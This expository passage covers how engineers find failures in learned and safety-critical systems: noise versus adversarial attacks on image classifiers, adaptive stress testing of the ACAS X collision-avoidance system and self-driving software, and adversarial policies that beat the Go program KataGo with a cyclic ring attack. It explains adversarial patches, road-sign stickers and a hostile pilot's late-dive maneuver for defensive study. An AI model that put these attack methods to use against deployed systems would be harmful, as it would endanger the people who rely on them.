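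That accuracy is good for estimating a distance but poor for estimating a probability. Applied backward to the distances found, the formula gives a frog rate of 0.0035 percent, about 60 times too low, and a poodle rate of 0.9 percent, nine times too high. A defender can therefore use a measured error rate to estimate roughly how close an attack can get, but an attack distance is a much less reliable guide to how often accidents will happen.

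Both attacks in the table were *targeted*, meaning that they searched for one particular wrong label. When the team let the attack on the panda end at any wrong label, it reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. This failure is eight times closer than the poodle and has a higher probability density under the noise. An attacker who wants the label "poodle" would still choose the farther failure.

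A flat boundary at 0.024 would make about 38 percent of noisy copies fail. The 0.1 percent in the table is only the rate for "miniature poodle", so it doesn't show that the indri region is extremely thin. The paper gives neither the rate for "indri" nor the panda's total error rate, and the classifier may well have labeled a large share of the noisy pandas "indri". Counting those labels would show whether the region is that thin.

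Training on noisy images and adversarial training both raised the noise level a classifier could tolerate and increased the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained classifier departed furthest from the formula, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. A developer who used only one of these measures would have undervalued the training that mainly improved the other.

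The match failed completely for a classifier of handwritten digits. Its developers had trained it to withstand small changes to every pixel, and it seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding makes small changes harmless but leaves the boundary far from flat. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, the classifier was 78.2 percent accurate, compared with 96.9 percent for one with ordinary training.

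Tests with random noise also exposed defenses that didn't work. Several published methods had appeared to stop attacks only because they made the gradient useless to the attacker's search. Ford and colleagues found that none of these methods improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Random sampling doesn't use the gradient, so it can't fail the way a weak search can.

### Distance from a noisy copy

A theorem about Gaussian distributions gives part of this link without assuming anything about the classifier. Take a set of errors that noise around the clean picture hits with probability $\mu$, where $\mu$ is below one half, and measure the distance from each noisy copy to its nearest error. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* implies that

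$$\text{median distance} \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality when the boundary is flat. So for a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps noisy copies as far from errors as possible. In the 1 percent example, at least half of all noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever shape the failure set has.

Ford and colleagues estimated these distances from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. All five classifiers they studied were already close to the limit, so any large increase in the distance would have required fewer errors in noise.

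The theorem covers noisy copies, and the clean image can be much farther from an error. Imagine a classifier that is right about everything within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong about everything farther out. The length of the noise varies so little from copy to copy that only 1 percent of copies land beyond 5.71, the same error rate as before. The typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, but an attacker who starts from the clean image has to move 5.71 instead of 0.23. The flat-boundary formula held for clean images in 2019 because real classifiers happened to have fairly flat boundaries near them, which researchers had to find by experiment.

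### When volume matters more than distance

Conversely, a failure region can be very close to a picture but contain hardly any of the noise's probability. Slight curvature in the boundary is enough to cause this, because ordinary noise moves a picture so far sideways. If $\sigma$ is still 0.1 and the nearest failure is still 0.23 away, but the boundary curves away from the picture like a sphere with a radius of 100, then at a sideways distance of 5.54 the boundary has receded by $5.54^2/200$, or about 0.15.

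| Shape of the boundary | Nearest failure | Noisy copies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bends away from the picture | 0.23 | 0.006% |
| Flat | 0.23 | 1% |
| Bends around the picture | 0.23 | 21% |

All three classifiers are equally vulnerable to the smallest attack, yet their accident rates differ by a factor of almost 4,000.

The shape matters less as the noise weakens. In *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023), the shape enters only through a factor that multiplies the exponential and changes much more slowly as the noise shrinks. At $\sigma = 0.1$, bending away more than doubles the improbability of a failure, from 4.6 to 9.8 nats. At $\sigma = 0.01$, it raises it only from about 275 to 278. The accident rate still falls by a factor of 36, but the distance now accounts for nearly all of the exponent. The nearest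 failure dominates in this sense, but the noise may have to be so weak that accidents practically never happen.

Dematteis and colleagues prove that the most probable point in the failure set controls the exponent under two conditions. The whole set must lie beyond the plane that touches it at that point, and the set must not become too thin around the point. If parts of the set lie on the near side of the plane, many regions that are individually less likely can together outweigh the region around that point.

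*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) notes that in high dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise falls in a thin shell far from the center, so the region around the most probable failure point may contribute little to the total failure probability. Breitung likewise argues that finding such points is not enough when there are many variables, and that engineers should study the shape of the failure set.

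The nearest failure can still help estimate the total probability of failure. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to find vulnerable regions, then samples there and reweights. The method worked on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 but can't handle images as large as ImageNet's. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues) also builds importance sampling around the most probable points of a neural network's failure set. Reweighting accounts for how thin a nearby failure region is, but it can't correct for a large region that the attack never found.

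### How often and how close

These results give two measurements for a single picture, the share of its noisy copies that fail and the distance to the nearest failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) proposed estimating the share of failures, on the grounds that proving a large network has no failures around an input is usually unrealistic and often unnecessary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the term *probabilistic robustness* for resistance to most changes rather than all, and presents it as a compromise between average and worst-case performance. Probabilistic robustness suits a camera with a known kind of noise, but it doesn't protect against someone searching for the remaining failures.

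Two older measures sound as if they covered both questions, but they summarize distances across many pictures. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, let $\rho(x)$ be the distance from picture $x$ to its nearest failure, measured by the largest change to any single value. For a chosen limit $\epsilon$, they define

$$\text{adversarial frequency} = P(\rho(x) \le \epsilon), \qquad \text{adversarial severity} = E[\rho(x) \mid \rho(x) \le \epsilon].$$

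The frequency is the share of pictures that have a failure within the limit. The severity is the average distance to that failure among those pictures, so a smaller number is worse. In the experiments, the limit $\epsilon$ was 20 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. One classifier might have failures within this limit for 60 percent of pictures, at an average distance of 18. Another might have less frequent but more severe failures, affecting only 10 percent of pictures at an average distance of 2.

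Adversarial frequency is a probability over the choice of picture, so despite its name, it doesn't measure how often a classifier fails by accident. For any given picture, a failure region that fills a fifth of the surrounding noise counts the same as a tiny one at the same distance.

### Attack budgets that don't follow the noise

The results so far all assume a limit on the L2 length of the attacker's perturbation. Under Gaussian noise, a perturbation's probability density falls as its L2 length grows. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that an L2 limit may not be realistic for images, but defend it as a simple case to analyze.

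A common alternative is to limit the change to each color value. For a flat boundary, the best attack then changes every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights all have the same magnitude, this is also the shortest attack, and an attack of length 0.23 changes each value by only 0.0042, about one step on the 255-step scale.

The likeliest failure and the attacker's choice no longer match when the weights are concentrated on a few input values. Suppose the likeliest failure, at a distance of 0.23, depends on just 25 of the 3,072 values. Each of them must change by about 12 steps, so an attacker limited to 8 steps per value can't use it. That attacker can still change all 3,072 values by 8 steps and could reach a different failure at a distance of 1.74. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the log density of the noise is about 148 nats lower at the second failure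 than at the first. The camera's noise would almost never produce the failure the attacker selects, and blocking the likeliest failure would not hinder the attacker.

Attackers who use *patches* may change a small area of the picture as much as they like. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each of its 7,500 color values by 0.5 has an L2 length of 43. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would have to move 433 standard deviations in that direction to produce the same change, an improbability of about 94,000 nats, but the patch is easy for the attacker because it covers only a small area.

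Random noise can make an adversarial patch more effective. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, from 76.08 to 29.78 percent. Adding Gaussian noise to the patched pictures reduced it further, to 3.40 percent. Some of the further loss may come from the noise alone, but testing patches only on noise-free pictures would still have understated the danger in use.

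Attacks on physical objects are limited by practical difficulties, not by the size of the pixel change. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has to get access to the sign and avoid attracting attention, and the sticker has to work from many distances and in changing light. A large, bright sticker may be easier than a faint change to every part of the sign, although the change it makes to the resulting photograph has a far greater L2 length.

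Accidental changes to images outside the laboratory don't follow Gaussian noise either. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives a change of length 5.54, the same as typical noise at $\sigma = 0.1$. The chance that the noise would brighten the whole picture that much is about $e^{-1541}$, but a cloud moving away from the sun can do it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that random changes of hue fooled the classifier ResNet50 14.6 percent of the time, changes of brightness 10 percent, and changes of contrast 2.8 percent.

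Training a classifier to handle one natural distribution of pictures can make it less accurate on another. In Ford and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training was 85.7 percent accurate on pictures with severe contrast changes. Accuracy fell to 55.3 percent with adversarial training and to 19.4 percent with training on mild Gaussian noise. Another classifier, trained on noisy ImageNet pictures, got 57 percent of very noisy pictures right, but only 10 percent after ordinary image compression, a change people could hardly see.

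### Noise and attacks in recent work

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found a further link between Gaussian noise and resistance to attack. It tested networks that add random noise to their own internal activity, patterned on the disturbance caused there by either attacks or Gaussian noise on the picture. Both patterns gave similar protection, particularly against attackers with full knowledge of the network, though the Gaussian version did slightly worse against small attacks. Patterns from other natural changes to the picture also helped, but less than Gaussian noise did. This fits the geometry, since Gaussian noise pushes in every direction, including the attacker's, while a change of brightness mostly pushes in one.

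*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) found that adding Gaussian noise and filtering the image each made classifiers harder to attack, and that using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. It also noted that no single filter or type of noise had proved effective across a wide range of attacks.

Both papers use noise as a defense. This is weaker evidence than Ford and colleagues' comparison, because a defense can help against attacks even if a classifier's error rate in noise poorly predicts how near its closest failure is. To test the prediction, researchers need both measurements on the same classifiers. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, makes this possible by scoring 13 training methods separately on random changes and on attacks. If the two rankings matched closely, developers could choose among training methods by random sampling,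 which takes less computation, but they would still need to attack the chosen classifier to find out how near its failures are.

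## Aircraft collision avoidance and the search for the most likely accident

An aircraft or a car meets new disturbances every second, and an accident usually takes a sequence of them. Finding the most likely failure therefore means finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes an accident. Engineers have built an optimizer to search for that sequence, and one early test was on software that keeps airliners from colliding.

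Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tracks nearby traffic and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in use since the 1990s, applies hand-written rules to straight-line projections of both flight paths. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how engineers compute the table. They model how both aircraft may move, assign a large penalty to a collision and a small one to each alert, and work backward from the moment of collision to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

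Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, so the accident record gives little evidence of how a new system would fail. Engineers have to use simulation to look for failures. They usually count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### A reward for likely failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The program controls the *disturbances* rather than the aircraft. Disturbances are everything random in the simulator, such as gusts, sensor errors and the maneuvers of other pilots.

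Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the simulation, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ the natural probability density of that disturbance. The likeliest failure is the solution of

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \text{ being a failure.}$$

The learner receives $\ln p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at every step before the last. At the end it receives a bonus $R_E$ if a failure has occurred, and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance $d$, the closest the aircraft came to each other. Its total reward is therefore

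$$G = \begin{cases} \ln p(\text{path}) + R_E & \text{if the path ends in failure,} \\ \ln p(\text{path}) - d & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

All failing paths earn the same bonus, so the failing path with the highest total is also the most probable. This step requires only that the logarithm is an increasing function, although the printed derivation cites its convexity.

The bonus for a failure must be large enough to offset the failure's lower probability. Suppose the most likely failure is 40 nats less probable than a routine flight. If the bonus and the avoided miss-distance penalty total only 30, the learner earns more by causing no failure. If they total more than 40, it earns the most by finding the most likely failure. The miss-distance penalty also helps during training by rewarding the learner for getting closer to a failure.

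### Searching with random seeds

The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the ACAS X prototypes as compiled programs with a hidden internal state, so the team couldn't save a promising situation and return to it. Instead, the learner picks a random seed for each step, and the simulator uses that seed to generate a disturbance. The same seed always produces the same random numbers, so replaying the seeds from the start recreates any earlier situation exactly.

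The simulator only has to reset to its starting state, advance one step with a given seed, and signal when the run is over. After each step, it reports the density of the disturbance, the miss distance, and whether a failure has occurred.

*Monte Carlo tree search* then builds a tree of seed sequences. At a point it has visited $N$ times, it may try a new seed if it has tried fewer than $0.5N^{0.85}$ there, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. It then follows the seed with the highest value of

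$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after that seed, $n$ is the number of times the search has used it, and $c$ sets how much to favor seeds with few trials. On reaching a new point, the search finishes the run with random seeds, which amounts to sampling from the natural distribution. It then updates the averages along the path and records the best run so far.

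The search resembles the attacker in the hundred-decision example who could redo one decision at a time, in that it keeps a promising opening sequence of disturbances and redraws the later ones. But it can't adjust a disturbance slightly, because neighboring seeds give unrelated numbers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in simulations of a car approaching a crosswalk. Tree search left a little unnecessary sensor noise in every step, which made the whole sequence less likely. A neural network that chose disturbances directly scored better in all three scenarios. It needed less than 1 percent as many simulator steps in two of them and about 43 percent as many in the third.

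### Near collisions in simulation

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew starting positions from a statistical model of American radar tracks. The search controlled the pilots' ordinary maneuvers. Once ACAS X issued advice, each simulated pilot followed it exactly after a delay of five seconds, or three seconds for later changes to the advice. The simulated sensors had no noise.

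| Search | Starting situations | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 situations |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 situations |

Given the same computing time, plain random sampling found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters. The search found no failure in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either because it missed one or because none existed.

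Most of the failures combined several pieces of bad luck. In one, two aircraft were turning toward each other and crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued its advice but before the pilots had begun to follow it. The aircraft that had been told to climb was by then underneath the other. This path had a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. Because this is a density rather than a probability, its size depends on the units, and it's useful only for comparing similar paths.

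Two of the three-aircraft failures differed widely in probability density. In one, an aircraft was caught between a second below it and a third descending from above, with a density of $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$. In the other, ACAS X issued all three aircraft the same climb rate, so they closed in without gaining any vertical separation. Its density was $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$, about 22 nats higher in log density. A design flaw caused this second failure. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

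These densities leave out the probability of the starting situation. The three aircraft began evenly spaced around a circle, all heading for its center, which is rare in real traffic. A failure that ranks as likely within the search can therefore be one that almost never happens.

To compare the two systems, the team ran a simulator for each from the same seeds and rewarded failure in only one of them. The cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't mostly involved an aircraft climbing, descending or turning quickly, partly because ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms. The search found fewer of these cases than of the reverse, but the counts don't measure relative risk, since the search looks for failures and can return up to ten related paths from one start. To measure relative risk, engineers used plain sampling on a much larger scale. Over nearly six million simulated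 encounters, the probability of a near collision was 2.18 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 in 10,000 with ACAS X. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the stress tests were part of the case for it.

### The likeliest failure and the worst one

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes the search for the most likely failure from *falsification*, which looks for any disturbances that make the system fail. Falsification methods commonly minimize a safety margin, such as the distance between two vehicles, so they tend to return the worst violation they can find, even if it is very improbable.

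Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the collision, and a simulator that lets other cars steer freely can always produce it. If falsification finds this crash, engineers learn almost nothing about their own car. A less violent crash that needs only a small sensor error and a pedestrian who walks slightly fast deserves more of their time, because it will happen more often.

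Likelihood also matters when a fix has drawbacks. In some of the ACAS X failures, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes until one suddenly accelerated toward the other as they were about to pass. The developers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier in such encounters, but pilots would then receive more alerts in the far more common encounters where neither aircraft does this. Too many false alarms can lead pilots to distrust the system.

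Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that finding the most likely failure also gives an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. As in the hundred-decision example, this bound applies to each path separately and doesn't limit the total probability of failure.

### When the search misleads

Once an optimizer has found one good answer, its objective gives little reward for finding a different one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) searched for 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian moved into a car that had already stopped. The car could not have prevented these collisions, so a failure with a high natural probability isn't necessarily useful.

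The team tried two changes to the reward. The first gave a higher reward for failures that differed from those already found. Of the next 25 failures, the pedestrian still caused 15, but the car caused four and the other six were between the two cars. The second change counted a collision only if the car had broken formal rules of safe driving beforehand. The team tested it with one car and one pedestrian, and the search found cases where sensor noise kept the car from stopping for someone crossing in front of it.

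Small changes to the likelihood term can also change which failure the search returns. In the 2019 crosswalk experiments, the reward for each step was $-\ln(1+M)$, where $M$ is the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and its average. Under the experiments' Gaussian model, improbability grows as $M^2/2$. One disturbance of ten standard deviations therefore has an improbability of 50 nats, while ten disturbances of one standard deviation each total 5 nats, so the ten small ones are far more likely. But the reward's penalty is 2.4 for the single large disturbance and 6.9 for the ten small ones, so maximizing the reward selects the less likely path. The decoder's most likely failure changed in the same way when its noise went from Gaussian to Laplacian.

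Even with the right formula, the search depends on a model of how people behave. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instructions, which contradicted TCAS. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obey TCAS after a short delay, so the search could not have found that accident. The simulation also left out the early warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get, so the sudden maneuvers it found are probably even rarer than their densities suggest.

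### Sampling the whole range of failures

Newer methods are designed to sample typical failures instead of searching for the single most likely one. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained a diffusion model, a type of model best known for generating images, to produce sequences of disturbances. They started with ordinary disturbances, kept the ones that brought the system closest to failure, retrained the model on those and repeated the process.

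One experiment compared a diffusion model with adaptive stress testing on software that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, with noise added to six sensor readings over 200 steps. The failures each method generated were compared with 1,000 true failures from a very long run of plain sampling. *Coverage* is the share of true failures that have a generated one nearby. The diffusion model reached 98 percent coverage and adaptive stress testing 0.2 percent, although 41 percent of the stress test's runs ended in failure. The stress test's crashes alone would therefore have given an engineer a poor picture of how the aircraft usually crashes.

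Missing some kinds of failure also distorts estimates of how often failures occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) studies a simulated collision avoidance system that fails about 2.2 times in 100,000 encounters. At that rate, 50,000 plain samples contain about one failure on average. An older form of importance sampling concentrated on failures with the intruding aircraft below and largely missed those with it above. The paper's new method, which adjusts each disturbance to the current situation, found both kinds. Its estimates were off by 18 percent on average, compared with 26 percent for the older method and 54 percent for plain sampling.

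These tests used research simulators. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies both approaches to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position.

| Method | Runs | Runs ending in collision | Average log density of the failures |
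|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The most likely failure is at least as probable as any that diffusion sampling found, so the stress test's failures were on average at least 1,380 nats less probable than the one it was supposed to find. The learner had become very good at causing collisions, but it had added noise that wasn't needed for the crash, which made its failures less likely. The team had limited time for tuning.

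The diffusion model is designed to make failures more common, so the 3.1 percent isn't an accident rate. Warner and colleagues set the noise at the maximum a safety specification would allow, so that sensors meeting the specification should do as well or better. The densities therefore don't describe a particular truck. Diffusion sampling produced nine collisions. In four of them, the truck could no longer have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and the other five pointed to faults in the planner.

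Two papers from 2025 extend the method to more complicated traffic. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* samples failures at a four-way intersection where the other vehicle's intended route is unknown to the car. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* pairs a failure sampler with a planner that has to get the vehicle to its destination without a collision.

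### A pilot who intends the collision

All of these methods, and ACAS X itself, assume that the other pilot isn't trying to crash. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X table treats the intruder's accelerations as random, with an average of zero.

Suppose an intruder is due to pass 200 feet above another aircraft in 20 seconds, and its vertical acceleration in each second is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 foot per second squared. The most likely way for it to descend those 200 feet is to start accelerating downward immediately at about 1.5 feet per second squared, then reduce the acceleration steadily to zero. That path is 7.5 nats less probable than level flight. If the intruder stays level until the last five seconds, it needs a constant downward acceleration of 16 feet per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, and the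 path is 640 nats less probable than level flight.

A collision avoidance system has a good chance of preventing a collision with the first intruder, because it has most of the 20 seconds to act. The second intruder dives so late that a pilot who takes five seconds to respond can't use any advice given after the dive begins. A hostile pilot would choose the late dive, and its 640 nats wouldn't prevent this, because many aircraft can perform a half-g maneuver. That pilot's attack budget consists of how fast the aircraft can climb, turn and accelerate, and how close it can get without arousing suspicion.

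When a pilot is hostile, the sudden maneuvers that Lee and colleagues could reasonably set aside as extremely rare become the main threat. ACAS X's table also contains situations in which neither climbing nor descending prevents a collision, and a hostile pilot would try to create one of them. In simulations, TCAS reduced collision risk about 62-fold when both aircraft had it and both pilots obeyed. We can't assume any of that protection when one pilot ignores the advice and flies to defeat it.

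To defend against a hostile pilot, designers would have to plan for the intruder's worst-case movements instead of averaging over all its possible movements. The system would then probably raise an alarm whenever another aircraft came close enough to attack, which happens constantly around busy airports. To find the pilot's best attack, testers would remove the $\ln p$ term from the reward and limit the intruder only by what its aircraft can do. Researchers have similarly trained opponents against Go programs with winning as the only goal.

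## Go programs and opponents trained to exploit them

An attacker in the board game Go has more freedom than a hostile pilot, who can fly only the maneuvers that the aircraft can perform. Almost every empty point on the board is a legal move, and a move that strong players hardly ever choose takes one turn like any other. Some of these rare moves may lose points, but improbability itself carries no penalty. Suppose an attack needs 50 moves, each of which a strong program would choose 1 percent of the time. The sequence has an improbability of 230 nats, compared with 35 for 50 moves that the program would choose half the time.

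In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They call the attacker an *adversarial policy*, a strategy designed to make a particular opponent play badly.

### Self-play

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

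KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each player is to win. The search plays out the promising moves and applies the network to the resulting positions, which usually finds a better move than the network alone. The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method Lee and colleagues used to look for failures in ACAS X. Its size is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

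In *self-play*, KataGo uses this search to choose the moves for both sides. The network learns to predict those moves and which side won, which makes the next round of searches stronger. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program "doesn't really have an opponent other than itself."

KataGo's natural distribution is the set of games it plays against a copy of itself when both try to win. This distribution changes during training because both copies stop playing moves that the network has learned to rate as bad.

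### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues gave their adversary *gray-box access*, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the result, but couldn't see the weights or compute gradients through them. KataGo stayed fixed throughout.

The adversary played against this frozen copy and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program looks ahead as if its opponent would choose the same moves it would.

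The adversary began with random weights, so it would almost always have lost to full-strength KataGo. The team started it against an early version of KataGo, switched to a stronger version whenever it won often enough, and later also increased KataGo's search. This schedule rewarded partial progress, as separate feedback did for the attacker in the hundred-decision example.

The first adversary exploited how Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory and won when KataGo passed too early. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20.4 days of computing on one V100 GPU. When the team added a rule to KataGo against early passing, the same adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

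The team then trained a second adversary against the patched program. This took 2,223 V100 days, just under 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The new adversary also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move was already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more didn't help.

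### A ring of stones

The second adversary wins with what the team calls a *cyclic attack*. It forms a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a large ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

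In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggested that the network may have learned to judge a group's safety by something like following its stones in every direction and adding up the liberties until the stones run out. On a ring the stones never run out, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the ring as much safer than it is. Loops cause errors in the error-correcting decoder in a similar way.

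People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

The trained adversary won far less often against programs it hadn't practiced on, beating Leela Zero in 6.1 percent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 percent. In these games it still predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo. Human players using the same idea beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai. The weakness was therefore common to several Go programs, though the adversary's way of exploiting it depended on KataGo.

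The adversary is a poor Go player in general. It loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

### How often the ring occurs by chance

None of these sources gives a measured frequency for large rings in KataGo's self-play. In the forum thread, Wu roughly estimates that the faulty way of counting works on more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games. Even when the count is wrong, the ring is often safe. Wu also found such positions too rare in professional games to supply enough training examples.

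Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Wu knew that Go programs often misjudged a related shape, the *two-headed dragon*, in which a looping group survives although it looks dead. But no program had deliberately played for such positions.

Even at a rate of one in a thousand, a million games would contain a thousand examples. Learning from them would have added little to the network's reward, because a simple rule that was right almost everywhere already earned nearly all the reward available. The adversary's complete games, with their dozens of strange moves, must be far less probable than a ring on its own.

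A person can also choose a position that makes a program fail without knowing anything about the program. Wu describes a whole-board problem from a Japanese collection of the early 1700s, built around a kind of fight so rare that a normally trained Go program is "basically hopeless" at it. The composer wanted a difficult position and didn't need it to be likely to occur in a game.

### Why self-play left the weakness in place

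KataGo's self-play training left it exploitable, even though that training used about seven times as much computing as the adversary's. We might expect self-play to remove such weaknesses, because the copies of KataGo compete and can expose each other's mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Self-play would reveal the weakness only if one copy let the other build a ring and then used many moves to surround it. But both copies use the same network, which wrongly rates the ring as safe, so surrounding it appears to waste moves and the search explores other options instead.

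The adversary had a separate network, which learned from the results of games against KataGo. If surrounding a ring led to wins, training reinforced it, regardless of what KataGo's network estimated. In self-play, each copy of KataGo searched for strong moves, while the adversary searched for moves that KataGo would answer badly.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor later researchers on the attack report a search rewarded for finding likely failures, like the one used on ACAS X, so what one would find has to be inferred. The result would depend heavily on how failure was defined. If failure meant only that KataGo lost, one copy would fail in nearly every self-play game, and the most likely failure would be a well-played game with no blunder.

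A more useful definition of failure would require KataGo to lose after its network had estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The search would then favor games in which both sides made natural moves until something went wrong. It would probably return a complicated fight that KataGo misread, though it might return a ring that had formed in normal play. Such a ring would have shown Wu the same fault in the network, but not how to steer KataGo into a ring in game after game, because the search would penalize the improbable moves needed to do that.

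### Defenses and new attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against an updated KataGo, even when KataGo used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days, about half its original training, and it won 47 percent of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits. It still used a slightly changed form of the ring.

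*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was the KataGo developers' practice of adding ring positions by hand, which they had by then expanded to a few tenths of a percent of games. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was a new program trained with a *vision transformer*, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. KataGo's network at the time was *convolutional*, meaning it mostly passed information between neighboring points, and Wu had suggested this might be why it miscounted rings.

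All three programs lost to newly trained attackers:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
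| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's defeats show that convolution isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because training only against an identical opponent does little to encourage exploration.

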